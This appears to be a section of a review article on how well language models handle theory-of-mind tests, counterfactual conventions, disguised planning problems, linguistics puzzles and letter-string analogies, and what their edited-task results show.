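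This is a good objection to treating the transparent bag as a pure test of belief attribution. But requiring the character's belief to differ from the reader's knowledge in every item would rule out all true-belief controls, including Kosinski's. The criterion makes more sense when applied to a set of stories as a whole. Ma and colleagues wrote 30 versions of each classic test, without Ullman's edits, and put the questions in six formats, from multiple choice to free completion. The three OpenAI models they tested were inconsistent across formats, so the doubts about robustness do not depend on the transparent-bag story.

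Shapira and colleagues accept part of the objection, remarking that a blind baby presumably wouldn't know what a transparent container reveals either. But they point to ToMi, an older collection of computer-generated transfer stories, some of which leave out or repeat a piece of information. These stories require no knowledge of materials, yet GPT-4 scored 52% on them, compared with 87% on Kosinski's transfer stories, even when questions about what one character thinks another thinks were excluded from ToMi.

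Ullman's question about Mark avoids most of these difficulties, since it requires only that Mark remember where he put the cat. The larger studies also differ most from Ullman's result on this edit. In his one story, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of 99%, but its immediate predecessor, text-davinci-002, was right 93.8% of the time when Shapira and colleagues asked the same kind of question about more stories. GPT-4 was right 68.8% of the time, which is lower but still well above chance. The six models in Nickel's study did slightly better on questions about another character than on the classic stories. In both larger studies, the models did far worse when they had to work out that a character could see the object.

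## Why the edited stories fail and how reasoning models handle them

GPT-4 usually answered correctly when someone had told a character the truth, but seldom when the character only had to look through a transparent container. Pi and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 scored 20% on such stories, wanted to know which inference the model was failing to make.

### Supplying one inference at a time

In one edited story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" in a freezer. She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The right answer depends on several facts not stated in the story: people can see through the container, Anna looks at it while reading the label, and she recognizes what she sees. Pi and colleagues added these facts step by step and checked which addition restored the right answer. They call the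 method SCALPEL (Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae). They adapted it from psycholinguistics, where researchers compare sentences that differ as little as possible.

Each percentage in the table comes from 280 answers, 20 for each of 14 stories. Guessing would score 50%.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
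| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads, looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Control: she reads, looks and recognizes what it says | not tested | 27% |
| Control: she reads, looks and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

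Explaining transparency made no difference. Strachan and colleagues, whose 757 human participants also failed half of the edited stories, could not tell whether people and models had overlooked the physics of transparency or had failed to update the character's belief. The new result makes overlooked physics look less likely for GPT-4, although Pi and colleagues allow that the model may still not fully understand the word "transparent".

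Stating that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score, but the model still chose the label more often than the contents. The order of looking and reading mattered little, so the gain doesn't come just from mentioning the container last. GPT-4 reached 90%, about its level on the original false-belief stories, only when Anna also recognized the contents. It improved in 13 of the 14 stories, so a lucky choice of wording is unlikely to explain the gain. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only to about chance, so it must have been missing something else as well.

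The two controls test other explanations for the jump to 90%. One is that the added sentence puts more words between the label and the question, which might weaken the label's influence. In the first control, Anna "recognizes what it says", so the sentence has the same verb and about the same length but concerns the label. GPT-4 scored 27%, which rules out the extra words as the main cause. Pi and colleagues think the distance from the label still helped a little, because 27% is more than the original 20%. But the control also states that Anna looks at the container, and looking alone had produced 40%. The reminder of the label probably made the model more likely to answer "jam".

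The second control tests whether any mention of Anna's mind is enough to produce the improvement. It says that she "visualizes" what is inside. GPT-4 scored 56%, well short of 90%, so mentioning a mental state can't explain the whole improvement. The control is imperfect because a reader could take "visualizes" to mean that Anna reads the label and imagines jam. Pi and colleagues designed both controls after seeing the main results and could run them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-3.5 they had used.

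The series suggests that GPT-4 has difficulty inferring that Anna recognizes the contents from the fact that she looks at them. But the sentence that led to success nearly gives away that she knows about the ice cream, because she can only recognize what is really there. The friend's message did much the same in the stories where GPT-4 had already done well. The difficulty may also be narrower than the series suggests, because the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 90% of Kosinski's tasks about mislabeled containers, each of which included a character who looks into an open container before reading the label.

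### Whether the missing step belongs to theory of mind

Pi and colleagues say that inferring recognition from looking is "arguably" a crucial part of theory of mind, and they think a reasoner with robust theory of mind should make that inference unaided. They also think GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns. Its scores improved when they added sentences to the stories, but those sentences didn't make the stories more similar to Kosinski's originals, so resemblance to familiar text is a poor explanation for the improvement. Keller and Eisenmann interpret the result as a gap in the model's representation of the world, in which case GPT-4 may still be able to reason about a belief once it has the relevant facts.

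Research on children gives some support to separating the understanding that seeing leads to knowing from reasoning about beliefs. Two- and three-year-olds have this understanding, according to *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test*, yet they often fail false-belief tests by answering based on reality. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a hypothesis called perceptual access reasoning, which holds that a child can go from "she saw it" to "she knows" to "she will search in the right place" without attributing any belief. If this is right, the step GPT-4 missed is simpler than reasoning about beliefs and does not require it.

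On a broader definition, theory of mind includes tracking what others know, so working out that Anna knows about the ice cream counts as theory of mind. SCALPEL can't settle which definition is right. But GPT-4 passed the false-belief stories and failed a simple test of working out what someone knows from what they see, which is roughly the reverse of how a three-year-old does. That is a reason to doubt that it reached its right answers the way children do.

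### New stories for reasoning models

GPT-4 answered Pi's questions without writing out a chain of thought. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tried the same kinds of edits on four reasoning models: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model with thinking switched on. They wrote new stories because Ullman's had been public for years and could have been in the training data. The tests appeared earlier in de Haan's bachelor thesis, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks* (August 2025).

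A response earned full marks if the answer and the reasoning were both right, and half marks if the reasoning was close or the model corrected itself when asked why. Each score in the table is the average over the two questions for that edit.

| Edit | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a misleading label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
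| Character cannot read | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Trusted friend's warning | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Character wrote the label | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Character learns of the move by phone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Object moved from *on* one thing to *on* another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

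The models solved most of these problems, including the see-through box, which is closest to the story that SCALPEL analyzed. Some of the lost marks also reflect awkward questions. In the story about the friend's warning, Jake knows that a box labeled "nike shoes" contains toys, and one question asks whether it is true or false that he is a shoe enthusiast who is delighted to find the box. DeepSeek R1 alternated between treating his delight as a fact of the story and as the claim it had to judge, without settling on either.

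The most direct evidence that thinking helps comes from Claude, the only model whose thinking the researchers could turn off. On the first five edits in the table, it scored 10 out of 10 with thinking and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes the label himself. Without thinking, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer, saying that Jake had put the toys there moments earlier.

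De Haan and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new kind of reasoning about minds. The example of Jake's shoe box fits this conclusion well, but ten questions is a very small sample, and "Why?" may have been a hint that something was wrong (Claude's reply began by agreeing that the questioner was right to ask). De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that Claude with thinking off is not the same as a model that never had the training.

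### Two stories with a disputable answer

The zeros near the bottom of the table, which look like the strongest evidence against these models, depend on how one reads two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back and enters the room. The model has to complete one sentence about where he will look for the flower and another about where he thinks it is. The answers scored as correct are the aquarium and the suitcase, on the grounds that Adu can see the flower there.

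Neither story says that Adu looks around. In Ullman's "on" story, John enters and "looks around the room". Ullman's story about transparent containers also leaves out this detail, but adding it did not help GPT-3.5. De Haan and colleagues kept the sentence saying that the character doesn't know what happened while he was away, but left out the one saying that he looks around.

A reader could therefore think the questions are about the moment Adu walks in, when he still expects the flower to be where he left it. Asking where he will *look for* it encourages this reading, because people don't usually search for something in plain view. Other readers will assume that anyone entering the room would notice a flower on a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on the stories, so it's unclear which reading is more common, and a score of zero overstates what the models got wrong.

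Still, Claude's reasoning on the suitcase story shows a weakness. Its summary lists the events correctly, calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. It doesn't mention whether he would see the flower on the suitcase. A careful reader might also choose the chest, but would probably consider that possibility first. The summary may leave out some of the model's reasoning, so this evidence is only suggestive.

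De Haan and colleagues suggest that the edits are hard because a solver has to picture the scene, which people do without effort. But the see-through shoe box story also requires some picturing, and three of the four reasoning models got full marks on it. That story states that "you can see what is inside", whereas in the flower stories the reader has to infer what can be seen. A SCALPEL-style addition, "Adu looks around the room", would help to show whether the models can't picture the scene or are reading an ambiguous story differently.

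### False beliefs where there are none

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that reasoning models do better on theory-of-mind benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, ParaphrasedToMi, is a reworded version of the computer-generated transfer stories in ToMi. Its 600 questions cover both false and true beliefs, and looking at the results for each separately reveals a problem that isn't visible in the average score.

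| Model | False belief | True belief | Average | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% | 19 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step | 76% | 58% | 67% | 34 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% | 36 |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% | 46 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% | 28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% | 29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% | 28 |

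OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions, which should be easier. GPT-4o, by contrast, did much better on true-belief questions than on false-belief ones.

The last column separates this leaning from the ability to tell the two kinds of story apart. Suppose a solver ignores whether the character saw the object move and names the old location in a fixed share *q* of the stories. It will get *q* of the false-belief questions right and at most 1 − *q* of the true-belief questions, so its two scores can't add up to more than 100%. A total above 100% means the answers depend at least partly on what the character saw. For o3-mini, the excess is 28 points at low effort, 29 at medium and 28 at high. More thinking made the model attribute false beliefs more often but didn't make it better at recognizing when the character had one.

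Kim and colleagues report that true-belief scores get worse as reasoning effort rises. De Haan and colleagues object that this isn't true of the full o1 model, whose true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort, while its false-belief score stayed above 95%. Not all reasoning models are biased towards false-belief answers. QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, got 90% of the true-belief questions right and only 27.5% of the false-belief questions.

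Errors in the benchmark could account for some of the wrong answers. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), which introduced ParaphrasedToMi, reports that the original ToMi stories often left an object's location ambiguous and that some of the benchmark's own answers were wrong. The researchers corrected these errors, though a few may remain. But remaining errors can't explain why o3-mini fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on the same true-belief questions when allowed to think longer. The models also answered the factual questions about these stories almost perfectly, so they hadn't lost track of where the object was.

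This tendency to attribute false beliefs closely matches what Pang and colleagues predicted for models trained on false-belief tasks. Outsiders can't check whether o1 or o3-mini had such training, and children make the same error without it. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reports that children who begin to pass false-belief tasks at around four also begin to fail the true-belief controls, and recover only at around eight to ten.

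One explanation is perceptual access reasoning, in which children follow the rule "doesn't see, doesn't know." In most of these controls, the character sees the object move, leaves briefly and returns. She can't see the object in its closed container, so a child who follows the rule expects her to search in the wrong place. The other explanation is that the question seems odd, because people rarely ask what somebody believes when the answer is obvious, so the child looks for a hidden mistake. In earlier experiments, children did well when the researcher first announced "a baby question." Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven on modified tasks, and the errors disappeared even where the rule about seeing predicts they would remain. The psychologist William Fabricius disputes their conclusion, and *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* defends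 it in reply.

Something similar may happen in language models, because a question about what a character thinks often follows a story in which the character is mistaken. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that verbs such as "thinks" increased false-belief answers even when the character had seen the object move. This wording also affected one model, Olmo2 13b, when the question was about the person who always knew where the object was. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat. Giving o1 the announcement about a "baby question" would be a simple test of whether the oddness of the question misleads reasoning models too.

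Kim and colleagues had some success with a different remedy, which they call thought-tracing. A program makes the model go through a story step by step, write down what the character perceives, and propose four hypotheses about the character's thoughts. The model then weights each hypothesis by how well it explains the character's next action. With thought-tracing, GPT-4o got 84.5% of the false-belief questions and 67.5% of the true-belief questions right. Leaving out the perception step lowered the average scores of the three models tested by 13 to 20 points, whereas leaving out the weighting lowered them by less than 5. This fits SCALPEL's finding that models do better when something makes them spell out what a character perceives.

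### Tests of newer models

GPT-5's reasoning sometimes relies on the research literature. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a version of the transfer task with four containers. Alice puts her violin in the blue container and goes outside. Her sister Beth then moves it to the red one and rearranges all four. GPT-5 had to estimate how likely Alice was to look first in each container. It gave the blue one 80–85%, compared with 59–71% in the human data. In 46–62% of its reasoning traces, it mentioned research findings, for example that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those findings typically come from tasks with two containers.

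Reasoning helps with some parts of theory of mind more than others. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did consistently better on questions about beliefs and intentions, but not on questions about desires. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, which adapts two classic psychology experiments to a game, leading reasoning models did significantly worse than older models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, still describes frontier models' performance as brittle under simple changes to the tests. That description is too broad for de Haan's study, where the reasoning models handled most of the edits well.

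A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave. A model gets credit for a scenario only if it correctly answers every question about who knows or believes what. All four scored above 60%, with GPT-5.5 at 67.4%. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, and people scored 87.5%. The new test used a sample of the scenarios and a language model as the grader, so its scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2023.

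In their remaining mistakes, the models attributed either too much knowledge to people or too little. Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew another man had volunteered in Ecuador, although Nathaniel joined the conversation after that story. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people off lists of those who knew something unless the conversation said explicitly that they knew it. Some of the official answers are doubtful, as with Adu's flower. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One of the models answered that he thinks she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and the post's author concedes that this answer is "not obviously wrong".

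## Familiar tasks under changed rules or names

Most of the edits to false-belief stories changed what a character could see or know. Researchers can also keep the problem the same and change the convention it follows or the words it uses. A person who understands addition can learn to add in base 9 from a short explanation, and a person who can plan how to stack blocks can still do so when the moves have different names.

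### Eleven tasks with an unfamiliar convention

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 eleven counterfactual tasks that use uncommon but real conventions. For example, some programming languages number the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and in one variant of chess, knights and bishops can trade starting squares.

In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100. A solver that keeps using base 10 answers 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9. A solver that remembers the instruction may still add in base 10 out of habit and then convert 89 to base 9, which gives 108 (one 81, no 9s and eight 1s). To get the right answer by converting, it has to convert both numbers to base 10 before adding them, so 27 becomes 25 and 62 becomes 56, which add up to 81, or 100 in base 9.

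Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and left out any whose answer would look the same in base 10, so a model that always added in base 10 would score zero. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step, with its comprehension check score in the last column.

| Task | Changed convention | Usual | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
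| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving objects' coordinates | North and south swapped | 98% | 71% | 100% |
| Giving objects' coordinates | All directions turned by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
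| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | Any key but C major | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 did worse under every changed convention in the table, often much worse, but most of the lower scores are still far above chance. In SET, GPT-4 was given two cards and had to find the third among the other ten on the board. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 61% of the time. Guessing would rarely give the correct answer to a base-9 sum.

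Chess and the turned directions are exceptions. In the chess task, GPT-4 scored 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But every opening in the test was legal under one arrangement of the pieces and illegal under the other, so if GPT-4 had kept judging ordinary chess with its usual accuracy, it would have scored about 12%. It may have applied the new arrangement about half the time, or it may have given nearly every opening the same verdict. Either way, it had stopped judging openings as it would in ordinary chess, but it did not reliably apply the new arrangement.

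The directions task required GPT-4 to place three objects in a room, and guessing would get all three right about 17% of the time. As a comprehension check, the model also had to write down the new coordinates of north, south, east and west in the same answer. When the directions were turned by 180°, it wrote the coordinates perfectly but placed the objects correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms. GPT-4 therefore failed to apply the new rule, rather than missing the instruction.

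The check gives less evidence that the weaker models understood base 9. Half of its base-9 questions asked for the number after one ending in 8, where the new rule matters, and half for the number after one ending in 0, where it doesn't. A solver that ignored the rule would score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so they may have scored near zero on the sums only because they didn't understand what base 9 was. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it got at least 80% of the questions where the rule matters right, about twice its success rate on the sums.

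### Difficulty, familiarity and worked examples

Wu and colleagues accept that a changed task can be harder for reasons other than longer sums. For example, a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its familiar key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

Scores seem to depend on how common a convention is, as well as on how difficult it is. Base 16 is further from base 10 than base 9 is and needs six extra digits, yet GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16 and 38.6% in base 9. Programmers often use base 16, so it probably appears far more often in the training data. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 scored highest on the one that guitarists most often use as an alternative. Swapping north and south, which matches the convention of some graphics software, lowered its score less than the other changes of direction did.

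Scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its base-9 score from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered its base-8 score from 82.3% to 60.2%. When Wu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, the base-9 score rose to 48.1% with one example and 88.4% with sixteen. The base-8 score reached 97.3% with one example.

Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in base 9 even after sixteen examples, and they doubt that a better prompt would close it completely. But the improvement is at least as informative as the gap. Sixteen examples can't supply the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must have either already had most of what it needed for base-9 addition or learned it from the examples. Both require more than a stored table of base-10 sums. The 38.6% that GPT-4 scored after a one-sentence instruction is therefore well below what it could do.

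### Block-stacking under other names

The changed conventions above require a different answer, but a planning problem can be disguised without changing its solution. A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. In Blocksworld, a classic example, the solver has to build a particular stack of blocks. It may pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, and may put it only on the table or on another clear block. A program can check every step, which rules out lenient grading.

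Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They then renamed the actions and relations, using misleading English words in one version, such as "attack" for picking up a block, and random strings in another. The prompt still gave all the rules under the new names, so it contained the information needed to solve the problems.

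With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems, 4.3% of those with misleading names and 2% of those with random names. Without an example, it solved one of the 600 problems with misleading names and none with random ones. The names don't affect a conventional planning program, because it uses only the conditions and effects of the actions. GPT-4 evidently depended heavily on words like "stack" and "block", but it also planned poorly when the problems were in plain English, failing about two-thirds of them.

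A year later, newer models had improved only on the plain version. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but 0.8% of those with misleading names. They also gave GPT-4 the key for translating the misleading names back. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could combine this skill with its planning should have recovered most of its original score. GPT-4 reached only 10%, which shows that its trouble went beyond working out what the names stood for.

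The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. The last drop is hard to interpret because Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the format, from English sentences to PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4 had done worse in that format even with ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of the preview model's reasoning, which would hurt it most on the problems where its reasoning was longest. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, so unfamiliar names were not its only difficulty.

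### Later planning results

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. In the disguised versions, they replaced every name with a random string. The table includes later results from their updated paper. The last row of the table is for a planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

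| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, repeated the collapse of 2023. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6% and almost matched the planning program. Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 disguised Blocksworld problems but only 35 ordinary ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on one type of delivery problem when the names were random.

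A model might pass the disguised test by recognizing the old problem underneath. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it regularly identified four of the eight types from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never identified the other four. By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by 7 in each group, from 141 to 134 on the unrecognized types and from 104 to 97 on the recognized ones. If its success had depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost more on the types it didn't recognize. Recognizing Sokoban from a list of conditions and effects is itself an achievement, although the model may then have used strategies it had learned from the familiar version.

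For the best reasoning models, though not for earlier ones, these results overturn the conclusion that language models can plan only when the words are familiar. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested one of the earlier models, Qwen 2.5-72B, on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing the names a quarter at a time. Its success rate was 67.5% with ordinary names, then 62.5%, 47.5% and 37.5% as more names were replaced, and 40% with all of them replaced. The decline looks gradual, although 40 problems are too few to tell neighboring steps apart.

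Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how well the model could interpret the vocabulary, because the problems were otherwise identical. But the additional failures included malformed actions as well as forbidden ones, and the checker rejected any action name that didn't appear in the disguised rules. A model that had found the right plan could therefore fail by miscopying a meaningless name. The experiment doesn't separate this auxiliary demand, copying names accurately, from trouble with planning.

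### Language puzzles with disguised spelling

Puzzles from linguistics competitions give the solver sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, from which the solver has to infer the grammar and then translate something new. The puzzles are meant to require no knowledge of the language, but a language model may already know a lot about it. GPT-5 can translate Welsh, so a puzzle about Welsh grammar is a poor test of its ability to infer rules.

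In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by disguising the spelling in 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Swapping letters at random would have ruined many of the problems. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The solver has to notice that the vowels go in pairs, so the disguise may exchange one pair for another but must not split them. Experts wrote rules of this kind for each problem and made up to six disguised versions. Two medalists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and found that the same reasoning still worked.

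The best scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5 had the best score on the disguised problems, with 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest. In a separate test, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions and 2% of the disguised ones right. In one case, it produced a correct Welsh sentence about a doctor going to Wales.

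This shows that some of the original score came from knowing the languages. Scores dropped most on problems about well-documented languages, by 59 percentage points on one Japanese and one Finnish problem. Memorized puzzle answers are a less likely explanation, because a similar gap appeared on five problems from 2025 that had not yet been published online.

The drop means something different here than it does in base 9. Unlike knowing base-10 sums, which leads to wrong answers in base 9, knowing Finnish helps a model answer questions about Finnish correctly. The disguise removes that help, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model's reasoning has got worse. The disguised score is a better measure of how well the model infers rules, and GPT-5 solved a little under half of the disguised questions.

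Unusual letter sequences might also lower scores by breaking into awkward tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this by splitting the input to a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, into single letters. Its scores on the disguised problems did not improve, so they think token boundaries are not the main cause. But the model had scored only 5% on those problems before the change, and results from such a weak model can't establish whether the same is true of GPT-5.

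They also report a stricter measure that counts only a model's worst result on each question across the different versions, and GPT-5 scores 29% on it. Occasional mistakes lower this score sharply, as they do in the all-or-nothing scoring of theory-of-mind tasks, so GPT-5 may be able to solve more than 29% of the problems.

### How people do on changed tasks

People also slow down and make mistakes when a convention is unfamiliar, so a drop in a model's score doesn't necessarily distinguish it from a person. The study by Wu and colleagues had no human participants, unlike later research on letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet. They suggest that people would manage with enough time, which is plausible for arithmetic in base 9 but less obvious for judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, where even a good player has to suppress a strong habit.

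The planning research tested people only on the easier version of the task, with ordinary names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early version of the 2023 study with the same main title, describes a test in which 50 people were each given one ordinary Blocksworld problem after seeing an example. Most found a valid plan, which supports the claim that GPT-4 was worse than people at plain block-stacking. If the names had been disguised, many participants would probably have translated them back into blocks and stacks or drawn a diagram, but it's unclear how many would have finished.

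*LINGOLY-TOO* comes closest to a fair comparison between people and models. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to an original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 percentage points and the models' average score on the same problems by 8.6, but the reasoning models' scores fell by only 5.8. Most of the participants presumably didn't know the languages, so for them the disguise took away only the familiar look of the words, while it may also have kept the models from using relevant knowledge. The results on these six problems therefore give no reason to think that reasoning models depend more on familiar spelling than people do. The result might differ on the harder problems, which only models have attempted in both versions.

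Time also matters for a fair comparison. Models without reasoning training usually answered after little or no written work, like a person who has to respond at once. Reasoning models can take longer. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview spent an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 seconds on one with misleading names and 111 seconds on one with random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. In those cases, it may have failed because it ran out of tokens before it finished planning.

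## Letter-string analogies with a rearranged alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, a solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another string in the same way. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people change i j k l to i j k m, because the last letter of the first string was replaced by the next letter of the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy using problems that require as little background knowledge as possible. The solver only has to know the order of the alphabet, which a researcher can easily change.

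The puzzles don't have a single correct answer. Somebody who answers i j k e has replaced the last letter with an e, as in the example. Researchers nevertheless score answers against one intended rule, so a solver whose answer is marked wrong may still have found an analogy.

### GPT-3 against university students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), compared the scores of GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and people on four kinds of analogy problem. Fifty-seven undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted the letter-string problems, which used six kinds of change.

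| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor (last letter moves forward) | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor (first letter moves back) | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

In the simplest problems, the second string has the same form as the first. Harder problems require what Webb and colleagues call a generalization. For example, the second string may have doubled letters, so that i i j j k k l l becomes i i j j k k m m, or it may run backwards. Some problems combine up to three generalizations. Others use words instead of letters in the second string. If a b c becomes a b d, then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot".

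GPT-3 did better than the average student. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', so if students got half of the problems right, GPT-3 would get about 64%. Its lead came mainly from the simplest problems. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse as the number of generalizations rose, and the same types of problem tended to be difficult for both.

GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, a test that Webb and colleagues invented for the study. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with an empty cell in the bottom right corner. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 blank, the answer is 5, because every row contains the same three digits. GPT-3 matched or beat people on three of four existing tests of word analogies. Students clearly did better than GPT-3 at recognizing which of two stories was analogous to a third.

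Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired "a very general capacity" to find patterns and apply them to new cases, without any training on the tasks. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the experiments with Mixtral. They confirmed the results for digit matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

### Bigger steps and a shuffled alphabet

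The first rebuttal was *Response* (Hodel and West, 2024), a commentary initially posted in 2023, within weeks of the journal article. Hodel and West doubted that letter-string puzzles were new to GPT-3. Webb and colleagues had told the journal's reviewers that a number of web pages discuss such puzzles, and ChatGPT produced examples when Hodel and West asked for them.

They therefore wrote versions that were less likely to be on the web. They increased the step to two letters, so that a b c d becomes a b c f and i j k l becomes i j k n. They also shuffled the alphabet at random and printed the new order at the top of the prompt. The new order began x y l k w b and later ran t n j r q a. With both changes, x y l k becomes x y l b, and t n j r becomes t n j a.

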